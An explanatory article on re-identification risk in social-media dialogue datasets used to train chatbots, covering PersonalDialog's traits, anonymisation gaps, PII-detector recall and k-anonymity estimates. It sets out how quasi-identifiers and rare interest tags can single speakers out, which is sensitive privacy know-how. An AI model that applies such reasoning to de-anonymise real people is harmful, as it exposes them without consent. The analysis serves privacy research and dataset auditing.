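# Re-identification and privacy risks in public social media profiles used to train conversational models

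## What trait-labelled dialogue data is and how chatbots use it

Trait-labelled dialogue data consists of conversations in which each speaker is labelled with attributes such as age, gender, location or interests. Researchers and companies use it to train chatbots to talk like a particular person or kind of person. Paid workers invented some of this data. Much of the rest comes from real people on social media, with attributes taken from their profiles and posts. Anyone can view this information, but it is still about an identifiable person. The privacy risk is that someone who obtains the data, or a model trained on it, could work out who the speakers are.

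PersonalDialog is a large dataset of this type, collected from the Chinese social network Weibo. *Personalized Dialogue Generation with Diversified Traits* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2019) includes a translated exchange from it. A man teases a woman for choosing fashion over warmth in the cold, and she answers that she is a tomboy who prefers comfort. He calls himself her elder brother and tells her to take care of herself. She asks whether he is in Shenzhen too. He has lived there for several years and she arrived this year, and he says they might have become a couple if they had lived closer before.

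The two short profiles attached to the conversation describe a 24-year-old man and a 23-year-old woman, both in Guangdong. The conversation itself reveals that they are in Shenzhen, a city in that province, which is more precise than their labels. It also reveals roughly when each of them arrived there.

### Why builders wanted traits

A chatbot that learns by imitating many people tends to contradict itself. Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, trained a network on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation and then asked it the same questions in different words. Its answers placed it in Los Angeles, then Madrid, then England, and gave its age as 16 and then 18. The network picks the most likely reply to each question, which amounts to a consensus of everyone in the training data, and those users have different homes and ages. Zheng and colleagues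 add that a consistent personality helps a system gain its users' confidence and trust.

Researchers have supplied the missing persona in three ways. Li and colleagues gave each speaker a vector, which is a list of numbers. At every word of a reply, the network combines this vector with the previous word and a running summary of the sentence so far. When it predicts the wrong word, the training procedure corrects the vector along with the rest of the network. Nobody labels the speakers by age or country, but people who write alike end up with similar vectors, so the network still groups them by such traits. Li and colleagues give the example of two speakers who both sound British. If the first has answered a question about where he lives by saying the UK, the network becomes more likely to give the same answer for the second, even though nobody has asked that speaker.

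The vector is in effect an unlabelled profile of one individual. The method cut perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 47.2 to 42.2. It also needs a lot of writing from each person. The 74,003 Twitter users in the experiment had each taken part in at least 60 exchanges within six months.

Traits written as sentences are easier to inspect. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) introduced PersonaChat, for which crowd workers invented 1,155 characters, each described in at least five sentences such as "I am a vegetarian. I like swimming." Other workers then played these characters in pairs, producing 10,907 conversations. The instructions told workers not to use personal information, so the profiles describe no real person. This is the safest of the three designs for privacy, but the hardest to scale because workers must be paid for every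 line.

*Training Millions of Personalized Dialogue Agents* (2018) describes a method that avoids the cost but also loses the protection. A program collected all the comments a Reddit user had written, split them into sentences, and kept those that had between 4 and 20 words, contained "I" or "my", and met a few other rules. The resulting profile resembles a PersonaChat character but consists of a real person's own statements.

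PersonalDialog follows the remaining design, in which each persona is a set of key-value pairs such as "gender: female". Given a post *X* and a set of traits *T*, the chatbot looks for the reply *Y* with the highest probability *P(Y | X, T)*. It turns each trait into a vector and merges the vectors into one persona. In the version that worked best, a gate with a value between 0 and 1 sets how much the persona influences the choice of each word. Speakers who share a trait value share its vector, so the builders need labels for many people instead of many conversations from each person.

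The gain from those labels was modest. Zheng and colleagues had a classifier guess the intended trait from batches of generated replies. It guessed gender correctly 77.1% of the time for the chatbot with traits and 50.2% for one without. The figures were 38.9% and 25.3% for age, and 22.2% and 10.2% for location. Human judges rated how sensibly each reply used the speaker's traits on a five-point scale, giving the chatbot with traits 3.97 and the one without 3.89. In *LiveChat*, Gao, Lian and colleagues (2023) built a dataset from Chinese live streams and found that basic traits such as age, gender and location had limited influence. Adding the basic profile raised the share of cases in which their model ranked the true reply first from 68.7% to 69.4%.

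Zheng and colleagues also used much less information in their experiments than the dataset contains. They grouped ages into four birth decades and locations into ten dialect regions, and left out interests and self-descriptions. Someone building only that chatbot could have collected far less detailed data.

### What PersonalDialog contains

PersonalDialog contains 20.83 million dialogue sessions, with 56.25 million utterances by 8.47 million speakers. Each session is an original Weibo post and one branch of the comments beneath it. The collectors started with about 300,000 users who had commented on news accounts and gathered those users' posts. They then took the comments and profile of everyone who had replied to those posts, so a person could enter the dataset by replying to a friend.

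Each speaker has five trait fields:

- **Gender**, male or female.
- **Age**, a whole number from 8 to 48. The builders blanked ages outside this range because they took most of them for fakes. The range admits children.
- **Location**, one of 35 values that cover the provinces and urban districts of China.
- **Interest tags**, about two per speaker on average, from a stock of 39,600 different tags.
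- **Self-description**, a short text in the speaker's own words, such as a quotation or a biography.

To keep out spammers, the builders dropped dialogues from accounts below a certain level of activity. This also skews the data towards people who post a lot, and an outsider can find out more about them. Zheng and colleagues masked account IDs and blanked out numbers, and they believe that nobody could trace a speaker from the trait information.

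A smaller version was uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, in May 2022, according to the file history in Hugging Face's *personal_dialog* (2022). This version has about 5.4 million dialogues, with gender, location and interest tags for each speaker but no age field, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for PersonalDialog*. The sample records give a city or city district as well as the province, which is more precise than the 2019 description. One sample speaker's interest tags include the name of a school.

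### How other datasets compare

*Recent Trends in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (Chen, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) surveys 22 datasets for personalized chatbots. Half of them draw on what real people wrote or said online, and the other half on crowd workers. Four store traits as key-value pairs.

In *Pchatbot*, Qian, Li and colleagues (2021) attached a masked user ID and a time to every post and reply, but no trait fields, so that a model can learn from one person's whole history of replies. They argue that a fixed profile contains too little information, and that a history also shows a person's vocabulary, interests and style of speaking. If they are right, a dataset with no stated traits can describe its speakers more fully than one with five.

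Two collections draw on what Reddit users disclose about themselves. In *RedDust*, Tigunova, Yates and colleagues (2020) searched users' posts for such disclosures. They released the traits with the IDs of the posts rather than the posts themselves, but a builder can use the IDs to retrieve the text. In *PANDORA Talks*, Gjurković, Karan and colleagues (2020) relied mainly on flairs, the short labels that Reddit users attach to their names, and on comments in which people reported their personality test results.

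| Dataset | Source | Size | What it records about each speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalDialog | Weibo posts and profiles | 20.83 million dialogues, 8.47 million speakers | Age, gender, location, interest tags, self-description |
| Pchatbot | Weibo and five Chinese legal forums | 198.9 million post-reply pairs | Masked user ID and times, no trait fields |
| RedDust | Reddit posts | More than 300,000 users | One or more of profession, hobby, family status, age and gender |
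| PANDORA | Reddit comments and flairs | 17.6 million comments, about 10,300 users | Personality type or scores; for some, age, gender and location |
| LiveChat | Live streams on Douyin, the Chinese TikTok | 1.33 million dialogues, 351 streamers | Age range, gender, province, details of the stream, persona sentences |

The number of people in a dataset is not enough to judge how exposed they are. LiveChat covers only 351 people, but they all perform in public, and the dataset has almost 3,800 dialogues per person.

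These collections also stay in use for years. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports a study of online discussion that used PANDORA six years after its release. Only about 3,200 of the users had declared a gender, so the researchers used genders predicted from users' text, which were available for everyone. They also sampled 600 posts and fetched the complete threads from Reddit again, which shows that a record in an old dataset can still lead to a live page.

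### From labelled corpora to pooled web text

Early chatbots learned to converse almost entirely from dialogue corpora. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) took an intermediate step in *A Pre-training Based Personalized Dialogue Generation Model with Persona-sparse Data*, training a model first on half a billion characters of Chinese novels and then on 5.44 million PersonalDialog dialogues. Most ordinary conversation isn't about the speakers' traits, and the researchers' matching rules marked only about 0.88 million of these dialogues as trait-related.

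General-purpose models have since taken over, and a developer can now give a chatbot an age and a home town in one line of instructions. These models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2023 that systems such as ChatGPT relied heavily on publicly available text. In their tests, human judges gave an average score of 0.949 to replies from GLM, a general model that had seen eight example dialogues in its prompt, and 0.878 to replies from the best model the team had trained on LiveChat.

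This reduces the need for labelled profiles, but the personal information is still in the training text. The search patterns behind RedDust find posts in which people write that they were born in a certain year, that they are flight attendants, or that they have just divorced. On relationship forums, people put their age and gender in brackets after the word "I", as in "[35m]" for a man of 35. With simple patterns of this type, Tigunova and colleagues labelled users correctly in 94% of the 250 cases that human annotators checked. PersonalDialog keeps age in a column that can be deleted, but a developer who wanted to remove ages from pooled web text would have to find them sentence by sentence.

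### How a record leads back to a person

Suppose a dataset includes a 31-year-old man in Fujian province whose posts mention that he teaches chemistry and keeps bees. The builders have deleted his username, which privacy researchers call a **direct identifier** because it identifies one person or account by itself, as a phone number does. His age, gender and province are **quasi-identifiers**, which many people share individually but which in combination help to identify him. His job and hobby are also quasi-identifiers, although they appear in the text of his posts and not in a trait field.

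Now an attacker finds the website of a beekeeping club in Fujian, which lists its members' names, ages and occupations. The list is **auxiliary data**, outside information that an attacker compares with the dataset. If exactly one member is a 31-year-old male chemistry teacher, the attacker can link that member's name to the record. **Re-identification** is this attachment of a real identity to a record from which the direct identifiers were removed. The match can be wrong, because the record may belong to another chemistry teacher of the same age who keeps bees but hasn't joined the club.

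### Three points of exposure

The released dataset exposes people most directly. Anyone with a copy can read and search the records and compare them with data from other sources. Some builders restrict access, as Qian and colleagues do with an application form. But once copies that include the posts are circulating, a speaker who deletes a post from Weibo or Reddit cannot remove it from those copies.

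A trained model can expose people in its training data to users who have never seen that data. It may repeat passages it memorized, and it may also guess facts about a person. Anyone who has the network built by Li and colleagues can select one speaker's vector, ask where that speaker lives, and get an answer inferred from people who write similarly. The answer may be false, and the user can't tell from the answer alone.

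The remaining exposure requires no dataset of conversations. A person can copy somebody's public posts into a capable general-purpose model and ask for the writer's age, home town or occupation. Zhang and colleagues showed an early form of this in 2018, when they used PersonaChat conversations to predict the speakers' fictional profiles. Their system had to learn the task from thousands of examples, and RedDust relied on patterns written by hand for each trait, whereas a general-purpose model takes the request in plain language. A dataset builder's safeguards have no effect here, because the posts come straight from the site where the writer published them.

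## What dataset builders remove, blank and keep

Zheng and colleagues built PersonalDialog on the principle that nobody should be able to trace a speaker's identity. They changed the data in three ways to achieve this and set two rules about who could use it.

They masked the IDs of speakers and posts. A Weibo ID leads straight to an account, so leaving it in would have made the other measures pointless. In the sample records on Hugging Face, the speakers in each dialogue are numbered 0 and 1. No ID therefore links one person's dialogues, although an unusual set of interest tags could.

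They also dropped dialogues in which someone mentioned another user with the "@" sign, because a username follows it. This protects third parties as well as the speakers, but it misses people who are mentioned without the sign. In one sample record, for example, a reply refers to somebody by surname and job title.

A program then replaced every number with a placeholder, to hide details such as phone numbers and addresses. This also removes birth years and ages that people typed in their posts, but the profile attached to the same post still gives the speaker's exact age. Names of streets, schools and employers usually contain no digits, so they stay in the text.

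Zheng and colleagues restricted PersonalDialog to academic researchers, who had to sign a contract forbidding any attempt to de-anonymize the data. The smaller version that Zheng later added to Hugging Face has looser terms. Its card includes a request for non-commercial use and a reference to a policy, but no mention of a contract. The loading script there links directly to the files and lists the licence as MIT, which allows commercial use. The card's "Personal and Sensitive Information" section contains only the note "Needs More Information".

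### Filters that resemble privacy measures

Some of the gaps in PersonalDialog come from data cleaning rather than privacy protection. For example, its builders set age limits of 8 and 48 to catch fake birthdays. As a side effect, the limits gave some privacy to a real 55-year-old but not to a real 8-year-old. Tigunova and colleagues similarly accepted only ages from 10 to 100 in RedDust, because their search patterns also picked up phrases such as "as if I am 5 years old".

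The builders of PersonalDialog also dropped interest tags that fewer than ten speakers shared, to reduce noise. Such a threshold could also help protect privacy, since a very rare tag helps identify the few people who have it. But this one applied to each tag separately, and Zheng and colleagues report no check on combinations. Several common tags together can single out one speaker, especially when combined with an age and a province.

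Further filters removed abusive dialogues, very short or long messages, and suspected spammers. All the filters together cut the dataset from about 60 million raw dialogues to 20.83 million, and from 12 million speakers to 8.47 million. Zheng and colleagues don't report how much each filter removed, so the total reduction is weak evidence of how well the filtering protected anyone.

A filter's purpose matters when somebody updates or copies the dataset. A builder who blanks unlikely ages to reduce noise has no reason to keep doing so once there is a better way to spot fake birthdays.

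### What stayed, and the claim about tracing

A PersonalDialog record can still contain the speaker's exact age, gender, province, remaining interest tags and self-description, along with nearly all the wording of their posts.

The tags also cover more than interests. "Post-90s", meaning born in the 1990s, is one of the ten most common. The Hugging Face version has no age field, but this tag reveals the birth decade of anyone who chose it. The tags in its sample records also include an occupation and a star sign, and a star sign narrows a birthday to about a month.

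Zheng and colleagues nevertheless believe that their speakers "cannot be traced based on the trait information". They add that they followed Weibo's privacy settings and that all five traits were public. They don't report testing this belief, for example by counting how many speakers share each combination of traits or by trying to find a sample of the speakers on Weibo.

The claim covers only the traits, but the dataset also includes what the speakers wrote. Public traits make the speakers easier to trace, because an attacker can see the same traits next to a username on the live site.

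### How other builders handle the same problem

In Pchatbot, Qian and colleagues replaced emails, phone numbers, account numbers, names and addresses with placeholders. They also removed "@" mentions, but as noise, because a mention often has little to do with the message. The masked IDs still connect each user's messages, an average of 32 per user in one standard version of the dataset, so a message that identifies someone also links them to all their others.

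Tigunova and colleagues left usernames and user IDs out of RedDust. They listed post IDs instead of the posts' text so that users could still delete a post, or remove their name from it, and have the change carry over to the dataset. But a post's ID is part of its web address, so anyone can open the page and see who wrote it, unless the writer has removed the name.

For *Discord Unveiled*, Aquino, Bento and colleagues (2025) collected 2.05 billion messages by 4.74 million users from public groups on the chat platform Discord. They replaced each username with a consistent pseudonym and hashed the user IDs, using a formula to turn each one into a fixed code. They also replaced user IDs inside messages but otherwise kept the text. Because the formula is public, anyone who knows a person's Discord ID can compute the code and find that person's messages, unless the builders mixed in a secret value.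 Aquino and colleagues concede that no process can guarantee anonymity, particularly when the data is rich in context.

Collections of conversations with chatbots have similar weaknesses. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built WildChat by offering people free access to chatbots in return for permission to publish their conversations. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), the researchers automatically masked names and email addresses, then removed other sensitive data that later studies found. WildChat also includes each user's country, state and hashed IP address.

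Researchers use these fields to connect conversations that may come from the same person. The method is unreliable because people share networks, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) excluded 677,000 conversations for that reason. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) linked conversations even across different IP addresses when they seemed to come from one user, but did not try to identify anyone.

*compar:IA* (2026) describes a stricter approach, used by the French government's chatbot comparison site. A language model checks every conversation for personal or sensitive information, and the builders leave out any conversation where it finds some, about 5% of the total. This avoids releasing partly masked text that still reveals who wrote it, but it depends on the model detecting the information.

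Builders of the huge web datasets used to train general-purpose models do much less filtering. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) concludes that they have largely ignored personal information, and that those who do filter it mostly search for fixed patterns, because running a model over so much text would take too much computing power.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. The dataset's builders ran a face detector over the images, and the download script blurs the detected faces unless the user turns blurring off. The auditors examined a random 0.1% of the dataset and estimated that the detector had missed at least 100 million faces in the full dataset. They found 139 images that showed a face and had text giving someone's full name along with their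 race, religion or sexual orientation. In 20 of these, the detector had marked no face to blur. They also found credit cards, passports and birth certificates, and estimated that the full dataset has at least 136,000 images of résumés.

### How programs find personal details

Pattern matching searches for text in a certain format. An email address, for example, is some characters, an "@" sign, more characters, a full stop and an ending such as "com". For credit cards, a program can also check the last digit, which a formula derives from the others. Pattern matching is fast and works well when people write a detail in the expected form, but it misses phone numbers spelled out in words.

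Names and places don't follow a fixed pattern, so builders find them with **named-entity recognition**. People mark the names, places and organizations in a collection of texts, and a model trained on these examples labels new text. It uses the surrounding words to classify "Jordan", for instance, as a person or a country. Qian and colleagues used patterns for emails and numbers, and named-entity recognition for names and addresses.

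Microsoft's free tool Presidio combines the two techniques, and many recent tests include it. A newer method is to ask a language model to list the personal details in a text.

### How much the programs miss

These programs are usually measured by recall, the share of the personal details in a text that they find. Three tests from 2026 show how much it varies.

Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, put invented personal details into 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones with typos, abbreviations or missing punctuation. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared four commercial and free tools with human annotations of 1,773 scanned documents. Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, used 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages and singled out the most sensitive details, such as health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

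| Detail | Text | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| US social security numbers | Scanned documents | Presidio 97%, Google 93%, Amazon 77%, Microsoft Azure 70% |
| US social security numbers | Messy artificial text | Presidio 100%, small language model 92% |
| Names of people | Messy artificial text | Presidio 95%, small language model 78% |
| Locations | Tidy artificial text | Presidio 73%, small language model 94% |
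| Locations | Messy artificial text | Presidio 46%, small language model 47% |
| Most sensitive details | Artificial records in 25 languages | Presidio 7%, GPT-4.1 74%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 77% |

Presidio does well on social security numbers because they have a fixed format. Its recall is much lower across the 51 types of detail in REDACT, and it found almost nothing for many of them. It found 23% of complete details but only 2% of partial ones, such as an initial in place of a first name. The two large language models found 78% and 84% of the partial ones. Presidio also did poorly on the mixed sources in *PIIBench* (2026), where its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.14 out of 1, the highest of the tools tested.

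The result for locations is the most relevant to social media, where people write informally. The test used invented towns such as "Salaston", which a model can't have seen before, so real towns may be easier to find. But Zafar and Nowaczyk counted a detail as found if the program marked any part of it, so a program that masked half an address would pass and leave the other half readable. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) similarly reports that Presidio caught emails reliably in medical and legal texts but often missed locations.

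Programs also remove text they should keep. In the medical and legal texts, Presidio often masked harmless text as dates. Hong and colleagues found that it labeled random strings of characters as identification or account numbers, and they had to check its results by hand. A builder who sets a program to catch more personal details will usually lose more of the ordinary conversation that makes the data useful.

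For medical notes, specialists treat a recall of about 95% as good enough in practice, according to *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026). But if one in a hundred of PersonalDialog's 56.25 million utterances contained a name or an address, a program with that recall would still miss about 28,000 of them. Qian and colleagues report no error rate for the programs they used on Pchatbot, a larger dataset.

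Better programs would not solve the whole problem, because they search for types of detail that somebody has listed in advance, and some clues don't belong to any type. In the audit of scanned documents, the annotators recorded eleven sensitive types, seven of which none of the four tools could detect.

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) gives an example from an experiment in which participants had agreed to let the researchers share their conversations. One text described a promotion to assistant professor in 2018, a popular online course in 2020 and a move to a senior job in industry in 2023. The researchers had already replaced the course subject and company name with placeholders, but the career was still recognizable. They concluded that such details are very hard to mask.

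### Control over who gets the data

Since some identifying details always remain, many builders also control access. PersonalDialog requires a contract, and Pchatbot requires an application form. The filtered compar:IA conversations are public, but only researchers can download the raw ones. *EduWild* (2026) announces a similar arrangement for 1,726 conversations with chatbots that teachers had set up. Researchers will have to accept an agreement that prohibits re-identification and commercial use.

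With an agreement, the builder knows who has the data and has grounds to act against anyone who breaks the terms. An agreement can't prevent a recipient from privately comparing the records with Weibo, and the builder would probably never find out. It is also much less effective if the same data is available elsewhere without one, as the PersonalDialog files are on Hugging Face.

A statement of intended use is weaker than an agreement. CommonPool's builders meant it for academic research and did not approve of its use in commercial products. But they chose a licence that permits commercial use, and Hong and colleagues found messages in which people mentioned downloading it for a company.

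Publishing IDs or links instead of the content gives people more control, because later users have to fetch each item from its source. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* does this with its WildChat data, so that anyone who uses the data has to go back to the official dataset, where the builders delete material on request. CommonPool likewise publishes links to images. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the links no longer worked, about a fifth of them because the website refused access.

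The protection is incomplete in both CommonPool and RedDust. CommonPool's table includes the captions, so a caption that names someone remains after the photograph is gone. A user of RedDust can look up the post IDs in a public archive of Reddit, which may still have posts that their writers have deleted.

Deletion on request only works if people know they are in a dataset. WildChat's users agreed to take part, but as far as Zheng and colleagues report, nobody asked the people in PersonalDialog to join a dialogue dataset, and most have no reason to look for themselves in one. Masking usernames makes it harder for those who do look, because they cannot search for their own.

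Builders may also say that the website hosting the content is responsible. One of the creators of LAION-5B, an earlier collection of links to images, gave this reply when someone found their own medical records in it.

### Withdrawn datasets and surviving copies

Discord objected soon after the news site 404 Media reported on the release of the 2 billion messages. In Gizmodo's *Researchers Dump 2 Billion Scraped Discord Messages Online*, a spokesperson acknowledged that the researchers seemed to have taken steps to protect people's identities, but said collecting the messages without permission broke Discord's rules. Downloads from the research archive hosting the files later stopped at the request of an academic conference's chairs. By then, a copy of about 120 gigabytes had apparently reached the Internet Archive.

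404 Media's *Researchers Scrape 2 Billion Discord Messages and Publish Them Online* also mentions a separate search tool that showed Discord conversations without anonymization. If the same message appears in both collections, the tool reveals the username that Aquino and colleagues replaced.

LAION-5B went offline in December 2023, after a researcher found images of child sexual abuse in it. In August 2024 its builders released a new version without the links to those images, but they could not correct the copies that other people had already made. There can be many such copies. By the time of the audit, users had downloaded CommonPool and its related datasets 2.2 million times, half a million of them in October 2024. Developers had also used parts of LAION-5B to train the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen, and taking a dataset offline does not change a model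 already trained on it.

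## How a few ordinary traits single one person out

Zheng and colleagues believe that nobody could trace the speakers in PersonalDialog from their traits. Whether this is true depends largely on how many speakers share each combination of traits, which we can roughly estimate from the dataset's published totals.

A person's **anonymity set** is everyone in the dataset who matches what an attacker knows about that person. If the attacker knows only that a speaker is a 23-year-old woman in Guangdong, the set is all the 23-year-old women in Guangdong. **Singling out** means narrowing the set to one record, whether or not the attacker learns the person's name.

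*A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) defines the anonymity set of a record *x* as every record *y* in the dataset for which φ(*y*) = φ(*x*), where φ(*x*) stands for the facts the attacker knows about *x*. An attacker who can't choose between three matching records will pick the right one a third of the time. The "correctness" of the attack is this success rate averaged over all records. The success rates within each set add up to one, so correctness equals the number of different sets divided by the number of records.

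Sweeney (2002) proposed a minimum size for these sets in *k-anonymity*. A table is **k-anonymous** if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears at least *k* times. Builders can achieve this by deleting values or generalizing them, which means replacing them with broader ones. Sweeney's example lists 11 patients by race, year of birth, gender and the first four digits of a five-digit zip code. Each combination appears at least twice, so *k* is 2.

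The same table shows that *k*-anonymity can hide which record is someone's without hiding what it contains. Both white men born in 1967 have chest pain, so anyone who knows that a man of this description is in the table learns his symptom, even if they can't tell which row is his.

### What the US census figures show

A Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees shared the medical records of about 135,000 employees and relatives, which it believed were anonymous. Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars and looked up William Weld, the governor at the time. Six voters had his date of birth, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three who lived in his zip code. The medical records also included date of birth, sex and zip code, so those details could be used to identify his record.

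Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) used the 1990 census to estimate that zip code, gender and date of birth together single out 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million people. The estimate falls to 53% when town replaces zip code, and to 18% when county does.

To get these figures, Sweeney compared the number of people in each age band in a zip code with the number of possible combinations of gender and birth date. For ages 19 to 24 there are 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If a zip code had no more than 4,380 residents of those ages, Sweeney counted all of them as likely to be unique. The zip code of the state university at Stony Brook, New York, had 4,666, so Sweeney counted none of them as likely to be unique.

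This rule is crude, because people can share a birthday even when there are at least as many possible dates as people. If 4,380 people were randomly assigned to 4,380 combinations, only about 37% of them would have a combination that no one else shared. The rule also leaves out people who are unique in more populous zip codes.

*Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) gives a lower figure of 63%. Golle took the number of men and women of each age in each zip code from the 2000 census and assumed that births are spread evenly over the year. If *n* people of the same gender and age live in a zip code, about *n*(364/365)ⁿ⁻¹ of them have a birthday that none of the others share. The same method gives 61% for the 1990 census, so the change of census doesn't explain the gap with Sweeney. Golle could not explain the gap, but Sweeney's counting rule probably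 accounts for part of it.

Both estimates depend on the full date of birth. Golle found that the share of people who were unique fell from 63% to 0.2% with only the year of birth. Half of the people under 50 shared their gender, zip code and birth year with about 200 or more people.

### When the dataset is only a sample

Most released datasets cover only part of a population. A record that seems to match the target may therefore belong to someone else with the same traits, while the target isn't in the data. Some companies and statisticians argue that this doubt protects people.

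*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) presents a way to estimate how likely a match is to be correct. The model uses the sample to estimate how common each value is, such as the share of people with three children, and how strongly each pair of attributes is correlated. A statistical function called a Gaussian copula combines these estimates into *p*, the probability that a random person has a given combination of values. In a population of *n* people, the chance that nobody else shares a person's combination is (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

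The researchers tested the model on 210 populations in which they knew the true share of unique people. With a 1% sample of each population, the model's estimate of that share was off by an average of 4.1 percentage points. When it gave a record more than a 95% chance of being unique, it was wrong about 7% of the time. An attacker can therefore often tell whether a match is reliable without seeing the whole population.

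For Weld, the model gave a 58% chance that no one else shared his three traits and a 77% chance that the match was correct. The second figure is higher because an attacker choosing between two people may still guess right. If the medical records had also shown that Weld had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%. With 15 demographic attributes, 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique.

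### How many speakers match in PersonalDialog

PersonalDialog gives age in whole years and location by province, so the estimate that 87% of Americans are probably unique by ZIP code, birth date and sex doesn't apply to it. Two genders, 41 ages (8 to 48) and 35 locations make 2 × 41 × 35 = 2,870 possible combinations. If the 8.47 million speakers were spread evenly, each combination would have about 2,950.

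Speakers are unevenly spread across the combinations of gender, age and location, but this hardly helps an attacker on average. The share of correct guesses is at most the number of combinations divided by the number of records, so an attacker who knows only these three traits will guess right at most 0.03% of the time. Zheng and colleagues are therefore right about nearly everyone when only these traits are known. The exceptions are people whose combination is rare. If 0.1% of speakers lived in one remote province and 0.1% of speakers were 47, there would be only about four 47-year-old men from that province in the whole dataset.

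An interest tag can single out a speaker within a cell, even though the builders kept only tags with at least ten holders. Suppose an attacker knows that a speaker has a tag with exactly ten holders. Each of the other nine has a 1 in 2,870 chance of being in the speaker's cell, so the chance that none of them is there is (1 − 1/2,870)⁹, or about 99.7%.

Even in a cell with 2% of all speakers, the chance would be 0.98⁹, or about 83%. That is an extreme case. It would require, for instance, a fifth of all speakers to live in one province, half of those to be women, and a fifth of those women to be the same age.

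Common tags can have a similar effect when combined. If 1% of speakers have a certain tag, that is 84,700 people, or about 30 per cell. If another 1% tag is independent of the first, about 847 people have both. The speaker's cell would then contain, on average, only about 0.3 other people with both tags, and there is about a 74% chance that it contains none.

A tag of average size falls between these cases. Speakers have an average of 2.187 tags each, and there are 39,600 different tags, which works out to about 468 speakers per tag. Popular tags such as "Travel" and "Food" raise this average, so most tags probably have fewer speakers.

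| What the attacker knows | Others expected in an average cell | Chance of a single match in an average cell | Chance in a cell with 2% of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, age, location | About 2,950 | Almost none | Almost none |
| The same, plus one tag with 84,700 holders | 30 | Almost none | Almost none |
| The same, plus two independent tags with 84,700 holders each | 0.3 | 74% | Almost none |
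| The same, plus one tag with 468 holders | 0.16 | 85% | Almost none |
| The same, plus one tag with 10 holders | 0.003 | 99.7% | 83% |

These figures assume that people with a given tag are spread across the cells like everyone else, and that the tags in a pair are unrelated. Real tags often break both assumptions. "Post-90s" adds almost nothing for an attacker who already knows that someone is 24, and fans of one kind of music may well like another. If a fifth of the people with one 1% tag also had the other, about 17,000 people would have both, and about six of them, besides the speaker, would be in the speaker's cell.

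Correlation between traits can also make people with rare tags harder to single out. Suppose a tag that names a school, like the one in the Hugging Face sample, has ten holders, all in one province and spread evenly over four ages and both genders. The chance that no other holder shares a speaker's province, age and gender is then (7/8)⁹, or 30%, instead of 99.7%. But the anonymity set would still average only about two people.

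An unusual combination, such as a 45-year-old man with a tag that is popular among teenage girls, has fewer matches than the calculation predicts. Counting the combinations in the dataset would give the true number of matches for each speaker.

### The same calculation in bits

Researchers often do this calculation in bits. Each bit halves the number of candidates, and it takes about 23 halvings to get from 8.47 million people to one. Gender supplies 1 bit, age 5.4 and location 5.1, which makes 11.5. A tag that 1% of speakers have supplies 6.6 bits, so two such tags bring the total to 24.8, slightly more than the 23 needed. A tag that only ten people have supplies 19.7 bits by itself.

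Cook, in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, calculates that zip code, sex and birth date supply an average of 29.7 bits of information. The US population is between 2²⁸ and 2²⁹, so 29 bits are enough to give each person a different value. But Golle found that only 63% of people had a unique combination of the three traits. Common traits supply fewer bits than average, so people who have them are more likely to share a combination with someone else.

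In their later paper, Rocher and colleagues tested a rule based on bits alone against 400 datasets. Its predictions of correctness were typically off by about 19 percentage points. Their own model, which also accounts for how unevenly people are spread across the anonymity sets, was typically off by 1.7 points.

### What blanking and generalizing achieve

If a builder deletes a whole field, the anonymity set grows to include everyone who matches on the remaining fields. Without the age column, PersonalDialog would have 70 cells with about 121,000 speakers each, which would make speakers with no tags much harder to single out. But a speaker with a tag shared by only ten people would still have an 88% chance of being alone in their cell, and deleting gender and location as well would increase their anonymity set to only ten people.

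If the age field is blank for only some speakers, the blank is itself a clue. An attacker who knows that PersonalDialog gives no ages above 48 can look for a 55-year-old among the speakers whose age is blank. If fewer speakers in that person's province have a blank age than are listed as 25, the blank narrows the search more than a listed age of 25 would.

Generalizing works well for the basic traits. Zheng and colleagues used four birth decades and ten dialect regions in their experiments. Combined with gender, these make only 80 groups, averaging about 106,000 speakers each, and a builder could merge any small ones.

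There are too many tags for *k*-anonymity to work, because at least *k* − 1 other speakers in the same cell would need exactly the same list of tags. The 39,600 tags can form about 784 million pairs, or 93 for every speaker, so many of the pairs that occur will occur only once. A dataset builder could merge "beekeeping" into "animals" and then "animals" into "hobbies", or delete most tags, but either change would remove most of the detail that the tags were collected to provide.

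Rocher and colleagues noted in 2019 that *k*-anonymity is hard to achieve in any modern dataset with many attributes. The mathematical problem is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time.

PersonalDialog also breaks an assumption behind Sweeney's definition, which is that each row describes a different person. A speaker who took part in twenty dialogues appears twenty times, and because the Hugging Face version has no speaker IDs, twenty matching records could come from one person or twenty.

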